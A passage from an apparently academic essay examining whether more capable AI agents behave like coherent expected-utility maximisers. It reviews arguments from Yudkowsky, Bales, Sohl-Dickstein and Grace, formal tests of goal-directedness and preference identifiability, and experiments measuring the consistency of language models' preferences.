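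This argument assumes that the AI cares about what happens and not about who brings it about. If it only wanted to hold C itself, it would not mind what its successor held. Optimisation could also stop the endless loss with a smaller change that leaves the inconsistency in place. The AI could pass on its circular preferences together with a habit of refusing any trade that leads back to something the successor has already held. The successor would then agree with the AI about each choice taken on its own, and would lose at most two cents to the seller, however many times the seller came back.

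### A board that votes in a circle

Some institutions under strong competitive pressure are exploitable in just this way. Bales describes a company board with three members who decide by majority vote. Suppose they are choosing between three sites for a factory, and rank them like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

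A board can have intransitive preferences even when each member's preferences are transitive. Suppose Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to choose Z over X.

A board like this will probably hold two votes and stop rather than keep moving its factory in a circle, so the order of the votes decides the result. If the members first choose between X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. If they start with Y and Z, they end up with X, and if they start with X and Z, they end up with Y. A chair who knew how the members would vote could get any of the three sites by choosing the order.

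Yet companies in highly competitive markets still decide by majority vote. Bales infers that the exploitability does little harm in practice, or that voting has advantages that outweigh it. The board could guarantee consistency by letting Alice decide everything, but few shareholders would want that. Bales also points to democracies, which compete successfully with rival states even though one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X.

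Bales calls these arguments "handwavey", and they apply better to an AI made up of many cooperating programs than to a single program. Competition also corrects companies slowly, since a company with a poor voting rule can survive for decades if its products are good. Developers can correct a program faster, because they can test it on millions of decisions and change it the same day.

### Are cleverer things less consistent?

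If intelligence made agents less consistent, optimising for intelligence would work against coherence. Bales mentions an observation from psychology that many animals come closer than humans to obeying the axioms. One explanation is that a cleverer agent notices more distinctions and forms preferences about them, which gives it more opportunities to be inconsistent. With ten options, there are 120 sets of three over which its preferences could be circular, and with a hundred there are 161,700.

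That number matters only for some ways of choosing. An agent that gives each option a single score can't have circular preferences, however many options there are. But a flat-hunter who compares one pair of flats by rent, another by size and another by distance from work can easily end up with them.

In his essay *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He observed that people, the cleverest animals, pursue shifting goals and sabotage themselves. When the language models of the time misbehaved, they did something ill-conceived that might change with small differences in the wording of the request, and they were almost never following some other clear goal.

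Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a survey of 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them his hypothesis.

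Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, the entities ranked higher on average for intelligence were ranked lower for coherence. At the same level of judged intelligence, raters considered machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this gap, because extra intelligence survives in a species only if it helps individuals to reproduce.

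The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the coherence question had several parts. Raters had to consider how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how far it avoided undermining itself. Someone who wants a good job, healthy children and time to read does not have one simple goal, but she may never work against herself. A rater thinking of simple goals would rate her much less coherent than one thinking of self-sabotage.

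Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and raised a further doubt. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand fewer of a crow's reasons, so more of its actions look pointless. Yudkowsky's claim is also about how agents look to people, but he meant that people would be unable to name a mistake in advance, and the raters gave only a general impression. Experiments in 2026 instead measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts. This is a different property from consistent preferences.

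Even if cleverer agents are less coherent, they could still be better at getting what they want. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that uses 80 per cent of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that uses 30 per cent coherently has an effective capability of 30. Selection for results would favour the second agent, even though it is less coherent.

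### Minds made of many drives

One theory of how minds learn suggests a reason why an intelligent agent might not be coherent. In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, proposed that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. In their example, a person finds it rewarding to see a friend smile, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a drive towards friendship that is active only in some situations.

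Something similar can happen in an artificial network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. The researchers found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's position, and they could redirect the network by changing a single activation, one of the intermediate numbers it computes.

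The network can have several goals and still be coherent. A utility function that assigns some value to the cheese and some to the corner, and subtracts a little for each step, might fit many of its choices. It would be a clearer sign of incoherence if the network set off for the cheese, turned back halfway for the corner, and then turned round again.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a forum post by DragonGod, argues that intelligent systems are unlikely to become maximisers of a single fixed utility function. Evolution selected for reproduction, but people and other mammals value friendship and play for their own sake, and different situations bring out different values. DragonGod asked one critic whether they would take a pill that turned them into a maximiser of some simple utility function. Most people would presumably refuse, because they would lose most of what they care about. But coherence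 doesn't require a simple utility function, so refusing the pill doesn't show a preference for inconsistency.

One reply to the post took a middle position. As an agent becomes more coherent, its drives interfere with one another less, but it has no reason to become a maximiser in every part of its life. For example, suppose someone who likes dogs and diamonds gives up three diamonds for an extra hour with the dogs on Monday, then gives up an hour with the dogs for two diamonds on Tuesday. They end up with the same amount of time with the dogs and one diamond fewer. To prevent this loss, they only need to use the same exchange rate on both days, and they can leave the rest of their values unchanged.

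Another critic pointed out that an agent made of drives could still build a separate system that maximises expected utility. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design such a system directly, because developers get capable systems only by training, and training produces bundles of drives. The critic doubted that this would stay true.

### A force and not a guarantee

Katja Grace of AI Impacts agrees that nothing guarantees coherence, but argues that agents with preferences are under some pressure to become more coherent, which makes coherent behaviour more likely. An agent may reform itself, its makers may favour more coherent versions, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

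Her example of self-reform is a program that buys its user a gym membership. It chooses one for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then saves $1 by switching to evening-only access. The user ends up worse off than with the $5 membership, paying $6 for evenings only and unable to attend the classes that were the reason for the upgrade.

An observer could invent a utility function that fits all three choices. Grace answers that the program may still be in conflict with itself. If it wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change, however its behaviour looks. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea and will probably drive off once they decide.

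Richard Ngo, commenting on the AI Impacts article, objected that nobody can yet say what these inner preferences are in a real system. He compared utilities to the health points of characters in computer games. Health points are related to real health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with the most health points possible would not learn how livers work.

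Pressure from developers is easier to identify, because they can change a program that wastes their money, whatever its inner preferences are. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still gives selection against exploitable inconsistencies as one reason to expect agents to behave like utility maximisers. It adds that reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, gives them an explicit objective by scoring their actions with a numerical reward.

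Sohl-Dickstein thinks the objective is less definite than it looks. In reinforcement learning, programs usually learn from out-of-date data and from other models that are also changing, so there is often no fixed objective. People then use the trained programs for tasks unlike those in training. Evolution doesn't simply maximise fitness either. A peacock with a longer tail may leave more offspring than his rivals even as longer tails make the species worse off.

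Competition may matter more in future. As *Agency and Coherence* points out, an inanimate environment contains traps for an incoherent agent only by chance, whereas coherent agents will seek out incoherent ones to exploit. Developers have generally trained machine-learning models in isolation, which puts them under less of this pressure. An AI that constantly bargained with other AIs would have a much higher *q*, and more reason to be consistent.

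Grace doesn't know how strong the force toward coherence is. After hundreds of thousands of years, it has not stopped people from making Allais's choices, although machines may be easier to reform than people. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to bother with, the prospect of loss must motivate it to become coherent, and it must be able to change its own preferences. The page adds that, for all anyone knows, the force may often be too weak to matter.

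### Why would an incoherent agent want to change?

The condition about motivation is puzzling because an incoherent agent may have no reason to change. The taxi rider has lost $150 and would rather have kept it, which looks like a reason. But the rider also thought each ride was worth its fare, and so could conclude that losing $150 in this way was a good thing. Grace says in a note that she is not sure a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

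An agent that values an apple at $1 in some comparisons and $2 in others will buy an apple for $2, sell it for $1, and be a dollar poorer. But if an apple is worth the same to the agent as $1 and also the same as $2, then by its own valuations $1 is worth the same as $2, and it has lost nothing it values. The inconsistency also affects other goods, since a loaf of bread worth $2 is then worth both one apple and two. An agent that took all its comparisons equally seriously could end up indifferent between nearly everything, and would then have no more reason to become more coherent than to become less so.

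People don't reason like this. Someone who notices that they are back in Berkeley without their $150 compares their situation now with that morning's, sees less money and nothing to show for it, and stops. An agent that works in the same way will correct itself. A different agent might compare A with B, B with C and C with A in its head without ever reaching a decision, then treat the three as equal to save time. In both cases, the correction depends on how the agent is designed to handle conflicts between its own comparisons. Developers don't have this conflict if their own preferences are clear, so they have firmer reasons to correct an agent than the agent has to correct itself.

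### Consistent systems with inconsistent parts

Developers may also get a consistent result without making any one mind consistent. Participants in online discussions have suggested that long, complicated tasks require consistency from the whole process that carries them out. For example, a language model might prefer a morning flight to a noon flight, the noon flight to an evening one, and the evening flight to the morning one, depending on how someone words the question. A travel service that uses this model could still avoid paying to switch flights only to end up back on the first one, if another program records the bookings and blocks any change that returns to an earlier one at a higher price.

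Someone watching the service would find it consistent, even though questioning the model would reveal inconsistencies. Yudkowsky's argument could hold for the service but not the model, because the company that runs the service loses money only when the whole system does something wasteful. The voting board is the opposite case, because its process is inconsistent even though each member is consistent.

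### Consistent where it pays

Bales ends with a weaker claim than the one he rejects. He expects optimisation to push advanced systems towards maximising expected utility, though not necessarily very close to it. They should come closest in situations they are likely to meet, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. Since they will work among people, they might avoid the kinds of exploitation people are capable of, and so behave like expected-utility maximisers in most of their dealings with us.

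That is close to Yudkowsky's position, and Bales cites his Arbital article at this point, but they differ in how consistent they expect the pressure to make an agent. A purchasing program that buys steel every day from suppliers who look for its weaknesses will probably rank their offers consistently. The same program may well have circular preferences about whether the company should sponsor an orchestra, a hospital or a football club if it is asked only once in ten years, because nobody has had a reason to check. An onlooker who found the circle could predict what the program would choose from any pair. To keep his claim, Yudkowsky would have to say that the mistake is too small to count, or that the program would have corrected it before it cost the company anything.

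## What an observer can infer from behaviour alone

Yudkowsky's claim is about how an agent looks from outside, so observers should be able to test it by watching one. They would need a way to tell whether beliefs, utilities and limited computation describe the agent's behaviour better than another description does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the best-known one.

### When talk of goals is justified

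Dennett distinguished several strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, asks what it believes and wants, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict with the intentional stance has beliefs and desires, whatever is inside it.

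Dennett held in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than an item-by-item list. The description may contain some errors, and two observers can reasonably disagree about how much accuracy to give up for brevity. On this view, talk of beliefs and desires is justified when it predicts a lot for its length. Fernandez used a similar test in his reply to Shah.

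*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three systems. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. For a thermostat, the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third system is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that can choose moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes six words.

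To predict a move from those six words, an observer has to work out which moves help to win. A weak player can't do this, but can still predict that they will lose.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. A device is something that follows a table of reactions, with an entry for each immediate situation. An agent has a goal and usually takes a step that brings it closer, with some unknown rate of error. The observer starts with even odds between the two and applies Bayes' rule:

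P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

The test case is a walker on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The walker is either a device, which reacts only to its last move and the kind of square in front of it, or an agent, which is trying to reach one of the balloons.

In a small example, the walker is in an open room with balloons ten squares to its north, south, east and west. It has just moved east and now takes six more steps east. If it is a device, the observer doesn't know at first how it reacts to an empty square after a step east, so the first of these six steps has a probability of 1/4. Each step east makes the next one more likely, so the other five have probabilities of 2/5, 3/6, 4/7, 5/8 and 6/9. The probability of all six steps is the product of these, 1/84.

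If the walker is an agent, there is a 1/4 chance that it wants the eastern balloon. The observer doesn't know how often it makes mistakes, so the probability of a step towards the balloon starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3, 3/4 and eventually 6/7. The product of these probabilities is 1/7, and multiplying by the 1/4 gives 1/28. The other three balloons add almost nothing to this. The path is therefore about three times as probable for an agent as for a device, and the observer should be about 75 per cent confident that the walker is an agent.

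Now suppose the walker goes twice round a block of four squares. Each of its four turns happens twice, with a probability of 1/4 the first time and 2/5 the second, so a device would take this path with a probability of (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Whichever balloon an agent wanted, half of these steps would take it further away. An agent would take this path with a probability of about 1 in 163,000, so the observer should favour a device by 16 to 1.

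Orseau and colleagues tested longer paths. Their results are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 means one explanation makes the path about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
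| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 92.1 with a fixed goal, 30.3 if the goal can change |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Behaviour can be far from optimal and still be strong evidence of a goal. The walker that wasted 30 steps still looked like an agent, because a table of reactions would hardly ever have reached the balloon.

The walker that changed balloons is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view. An observer who assumes a single fixed goal concludes that the walker is a device, while one who lets the goal change concludes with great confidence that it is an agent. A system can therefore look like an agent without looking coherent, and a mind made of drives that take turns could easily do so.

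The result also depends on what counts as a device. If the observer allows every possible program, some of those programs are themselves planners with goals, so the agent explanation can be only a limited amount better than the device explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for their running time as well as their length. But if agents' planning is not penalised, nearly everything may look like an agent, so they propose a handicap for agents too.

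### Better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a table of reactions. They take a utility function and, for each level of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. For a single decision, this gives the noisy choice rule that Ortega and Braun derived, without any starting habits. They then pick the level of success that predicts the agent best. The score is

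average of ln *p*(action under that model) − average of ln *p*(action under pure chance).

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing by coin toss averages ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible with two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because that is just as unlikely to be an accident. The measure could give the mouse that runs away a negative score, but MacDermott and colleagues left out the sign for simplicity.

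If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the method searches a class of them for the one with the highest score. This can find the wrong goal. In one experiment, a simulated walker had to reach a target region while avoiding a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the region, the walker's score for the true goal fell, because more ways of walking would have succeeded by accident. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because it always headed for the nearest target squares, which made reaching those squares look like its only goal.

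Any agent that doesn't choose at random gets the maximum score when goals are measured over its own actions, which is the same problem as in Shah's example of the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer measure goals only over other things, such as where the robot ends up. The observer therefore has to choose which outcomes are relevant, and may get a misleadingly low score if they leave out the one the agent is pursuing.

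An observer does not have to wait long to use the measure. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's result. But for the same reason, the observer may be unable to tell whether the agent wants tomorrow's state for its own sake or as a step towards something later.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that wants cheese may want this piece or any piece, now or tomorrow, and each answer gives a different goal to test. Other agents make the goal harder to infer. A mouse racing a rival may move away from the cheese as a bluff or just because it has a poor sense of smell, and working out what each mouse believes about the other soon becomes intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude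 that any score only measures how well a formal model fits a system.

Yudkowsky could accept that conclusion, since his claim was always relative to an observer. Anyone testing the claim should therefore say beforehand which model they are using.

### Is it a strange goal or bad planning?

Even an observer who knows exactly how an agent chooses can't fully recover its utilities. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour doesn't reveal any bonus that depends only on the agent's state and cancels out over time. For example, a traveller who gained five units of utility on reaching San Jose and lost the same amount, adjusted for the delay, on leaving would make the same trips as before. Observers can also go wrong by misjudging how much an agent cares about the future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential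 Discounting* (2024) shows that utilities inferred from an agent with one attitude to delay may give the wrong predictions for an agent with another.

The problem is much worse if the observer doesn't know how well the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function *R*, which scores what happens, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy π:

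*p*(*R*) = π.

The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out the other two. Suppose that a shopper always takes an apple when offered an apple or a slice of cake. At least three descriptions fit:

| Planner | Reward for apple | Reward for cake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Apple |
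| Anti-rational: takes whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Apple |
| Ignores rewards: always takes the apple | 0 | 0 | Apple |

A shopper who takes apples may love them, hate them and choose badly, or not care and take them anyway. Any reward function fits the shopper's behaviour if one can freely choose the planner, the procedure that turns a reward function into actions. More observation won't help, because the proof of this already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

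One would expect a preference for simple explanations to rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it doesn't. Let *K* be the length of the shortest program that writes out a planner and a reward function. Start with any pair (*p*, *R*) that fits, including the true one. A few extra lines of code can run *p* on *R* to get the policy, turn the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, and set all the rewards to zero. So

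*K*(planner that ignores rewards, 0) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of those extra lines. The strange description is therefore never much longer than the true one. The anti-rational description needs only two extra minus signs. Shah's recipe, which rewards an agent for doing whatever it does, passes the simplicity test in the same way.

The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the true description is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also suspect, but do not prove, that the description most people would call sensible is much longer than the strange ones. One reason is that a sensible description would have to include a person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Another is that people disagree about what counts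 as a bias. In a 1974 study of Allais's puzzle, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

All three descriptions of the shopper predict the same choices, so an observer can predict what an agent will do without being able to tell which of its choices are mistakes. Yudkowsky's claim is about mistakes, so testing it requires a standard that doesn't come from the agent's behaviour. Chess has one, because everybody knows what counts as winning. For an agent with unknown goals, an observer could assume that strong optimisation has made the planner nearly rational, which selects the first row of the table. But then the agent's behaviour can't also be evidence that its planner is rational.

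This supports Shah more than anyone else, but it doesn't make the question hopeless. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which goals are likely and what reasonable planning looks like. Theories of bounded rationality could in principle also narrow down the possible planners, though Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to be extremely difficult in practice.

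### Reading beliefs from choices

An observer who knows an agent's goals can learn much more about its beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step tasks, its choices reveal how its environment works.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the state it is in, doesn't choose at random, and accepts goals as instructions. A goal may have up to *n* steps, and an agent with failure rate δ achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. They don't assume any of the axioms of rational choice.

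In the proof, the observer offers the agent a choice between two results. Suppose a lever releases a red ball 30 per cent of the time, and the observer doesn't know this. The observer tells the agent to pull it ten times and get either at most *r* red balls or more than *r*, and to show its choice by its first move. If *r* is 2, "more than 2" has a 62 per cent chance, so a perfect agent chooses that. If *r* is 3, "at most 3" has a 65 per cent chance, so the agent switches. The observer sees the switch at 3 out of 10 and concludes that the lever's probability is about 0.3.

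In general, if *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the error of the observer's estimate is at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If *P* is 0.5, an observer can estimate it to within 0.07 from the behaviour of a perfect agent that can handle goals with 101 steps, and to within 0.007 if the agent can handle 10,001 steps. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate must handle goals with about twice as many steps to give the same accuracy. The bound is much less useful for rare events, and an agent can know little about them even if it is good at nearly everything. If *P* is 0.001, the estimate from a perfect agent that can handle 101 steps may be off by 0.0045, more than four times the true probability.

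Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Such an agent needs to know which lever gives a red ball more often, but not whether the probabilities are 30 and 20 per cent or 90 and 80. An observer may therefore learn nothing useful about the probabilities from the agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect.

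Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or can't see the whole state, if their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two results always gets at least half the best possible chance, and an observer learns nothing from its choices. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives similar requirements for agents that only have to do well on average.

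Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can then succeed by wandering at random, and may not know when it has reached its goal. It only needs to get the opening choice between the two results right. The theorem might fail if the agent had to hurry.

These theorems support the half of Yudkowsky's claim that concerns beliefs, and they assume only that the agent is competent. They show that a capable agent must act as if it knew roughly the right probabilities, though its estimates for the possible results of one action might add up to slightly more than 1. Savage's theorem can fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random, so it doesn't show that the agent has learned anything. The new theorems can't support the other half of the claim, because the observer supplies the goals.

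### Predicting an agent somewhere new

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer may be unable to predict what an AI will do in a different environment, even if the observer knows that the AI maximises expected utility, what its utilities are, and that it correctly predicts the effect of every decision in its present environment.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The AI might have either of two models of how the disease works. Both fit everything anyone has seen, but they imply different rates of success for the new patients:

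| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under the other model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will give the new patients B if it has one model and A if it has the other. The doctors can't infer which model it has from its past choices, even though those choices were all perfectly coherent.

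Watching the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities and sometimes lets an observer rule out a decision. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something relevant has changed can't rule out any decision. Limited rationality makes prediction harder still. If the AI reliably notices only large differences between options, the observer can rule out a decision only when another is better by a wide margin under every model that fits the observed behaviour.

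### Telling a shortcut from random error

Both the agent-or-device test and the maximum-entropy measure treat an agent's shortcomings as random error. Theorists of bounded rationality reject this assumption, so an observer cannot use either method to decide between their view and Yudkowsky's without adding a third hypothesis, that the system is an agent pursuing a goal with a systematic shortcut.

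Suppose a walker wants to reach a known balloon and takes the wrong turning at 20 per cent of junctions. Left is correct at half of the junctions. If the errors are random, an observer does best by giving the correct turning a probability of 0.8 every time, which scores −0.50 on average, the same as for the mouse. If instead the walker uses a shortcut that favours left, so that it never errs when it should turn left but errs 40 per cent of the time when it should turn right, an observer who knows this scores −0.34 on average. Over 100 junctions, the description with the shortcut makes this walker's choices about 13 million times as probable as the description with random error does.

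An observer can therefore detect a systematic shortcut quickly, as long as the goal is known. The informative experiment is to repeat the test on increasingly capable walkers. Yudkowsky would expect the preference for left turns to disappear, leaving only errors that nobody can predict. If the preference remained because correcting it would take too much computation, the theorists of bounded rationality would be right. If the walker stopped wasting steps but its choices between balloons still fitted no utility function, that would support Thornley and the defenders of other decision rules.

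Researchers must also control which situations the agent faces in such an experiment, since an agent that never meets a right turn won't show its bias. They can do this with software by running many copies in different situations, and they can also look inside the software. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal workings are consistent with having beliefs and pursuing a goal, without asking whether that description predicts its behaviour better than physics does. This could reveal things that behaviour does not settle, such as which model the medical AI has, but it would not test how the agent looks from outside.

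## Whether the choices of stronger language models fit a single utility function

A language model is a program trained to predict text, which developers usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers can give fresh copies of the same model thousands of choices and vary the wording. If optimisation removes inconsistencies, the choices of more capable models should fit a single utility function better than those of weaker ones.

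### Circles and noisy rankings

The simplest test is to count preference cycles. Researchers ask a model to choose between x and y, y and z, and x and z. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so a model that chose by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

A model may also answer the same question differently on different occasions. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to handle this in 1927. In a Thurstonian model, the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the chooser takes whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. If the utilities vary independently, then

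P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. For example, if the means differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the chooser takes x about 84 per cent of the time. Researchers fit the means and variances to some of a model's choices and then check how many of the others they predict.

A single noisy ranking should also leave a pattern in the percentages. If x beats y 70 per cent of the time and y beats z 80 per cent of the time, x should beat z at least 80 per cent of the time, because x is even further above z than y is. This rule is called strong stochastic transitivity:

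*p*(x over z) ≥ the larger of *p*(x over y) and *p*(y over z), whenever both are at least ½.

The rule holds if every outcome's utility is equally noisy, but it can fail if some are noisier than others. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 1.1, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0. Then y beats z 98 per cent of the time and x beats y 51 per cent of the time, but x beats z only 64 per cent of the time. That is still more than half, because a Thurstonian model with independent noise can never produce a cycle in which x usually beats y, y usually beats z, and z usually beats x.

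### Shopping at different prices

Economists have another test, which uses purchases instead of pairwise choices. Suppose a shopper spends $10 a day on apples and bananas:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 bananas | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 bananas | $8 |

On each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's fruit and had $2 left over. Monday's choice therefore implies that Monday's fruit is better, while Tuesday's choice implies the opposite. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out this contradiction. If a chain of purchases shows that one bundle is at least as good as another, the shopper must never buy the second when the first would have cost less.

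Afriat's theorem, from 1967, states that a finite set of purchases obeys GARP exactly when there is a continuous, concave utility function, increasing in the goods, for which every purchase was the best one affordable. To find out, one looks for a utility *uₜ* and a positive number *λₜ*, the value of an extra dollar, for each purchase *t*, such that

*uₛ* − *uₜ* ≤ *λₜ* × (cost of bundle *s* at *t*'s prices − cost of bundle *t* at *t*'s prices)

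for every pair of purchases. For the fruit, this requires Tuesday's utility to be lower than Monday's by at least 2*λ*(Monday), and Monday's to be lower than Tuesday's by at least 2*λ*(Tuesday). No numbers satisfy both.

Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function is weak here, because the test defines outcomes as quantities of goods and assumes that more is better. We can also measure the size of a violation. In the example, the contradiction disappears if we count a bundle as affordable only when it costs less than 80 per cent of the budget, so the shopper scores 0.8 on a scale where 1 is consistent.

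*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using tests like this to evaluate and train language models. Andrews reports no experiment of his own, but describes one from 2023 in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend in four areas, including food and risky investments. The model averaged more than 0.997, better than people in comparable experiments. But each problem had only two goods, and there were few budgets, which limited how often its choices could conflict. Andrews also cites a study in which telling models to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert, made their purchases much less consistent.

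### Kayaks, poverty and asteroids

The strongest evidence for a trend comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented every pair in both orders and combined the answers, and in most experiments they asked each question ten times. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they concentrated on pairs that earlier answers had left uncertain.

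"Utility Engineering" measured capability by each model's score on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam. As scores rose, models became less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, these circles made up less than 1 per cent of the sampled trios. A fitted Thurstonian model, which gives each option a utility that varies randomly around an average, also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

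Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether the models valued lotteries at their expected utility. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. The gap was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as with an election whose possible winners it had already ranked. For these lotteries, the correlation between a model's exam score and the size of the gap was −0.676, so differences in score account for about 46 per cent of the variation in the gap between models.

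This test is demanding because a Thurstonian utility depends on how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from choices between gambles. A model could obey all four of their axioms and still fail if the reliability of its choices did not reflect the size of the differences in utility. The two kinds of utility agree more closely in larger models, and this is better evidence for an expected-utility description than the lack of cycles in the models' preferences, which shows only that a model can rank the outcomes.

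Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version depended on how they asked the questions. The utilities stayed similar across seven languages and different wordings and labels, and when the prompt included long stretches of unrelated computer code. But Andrews cites later stress tests in which Ajayi and colleagues found substantial remaining incoherence, and considers the strength of the result contested.

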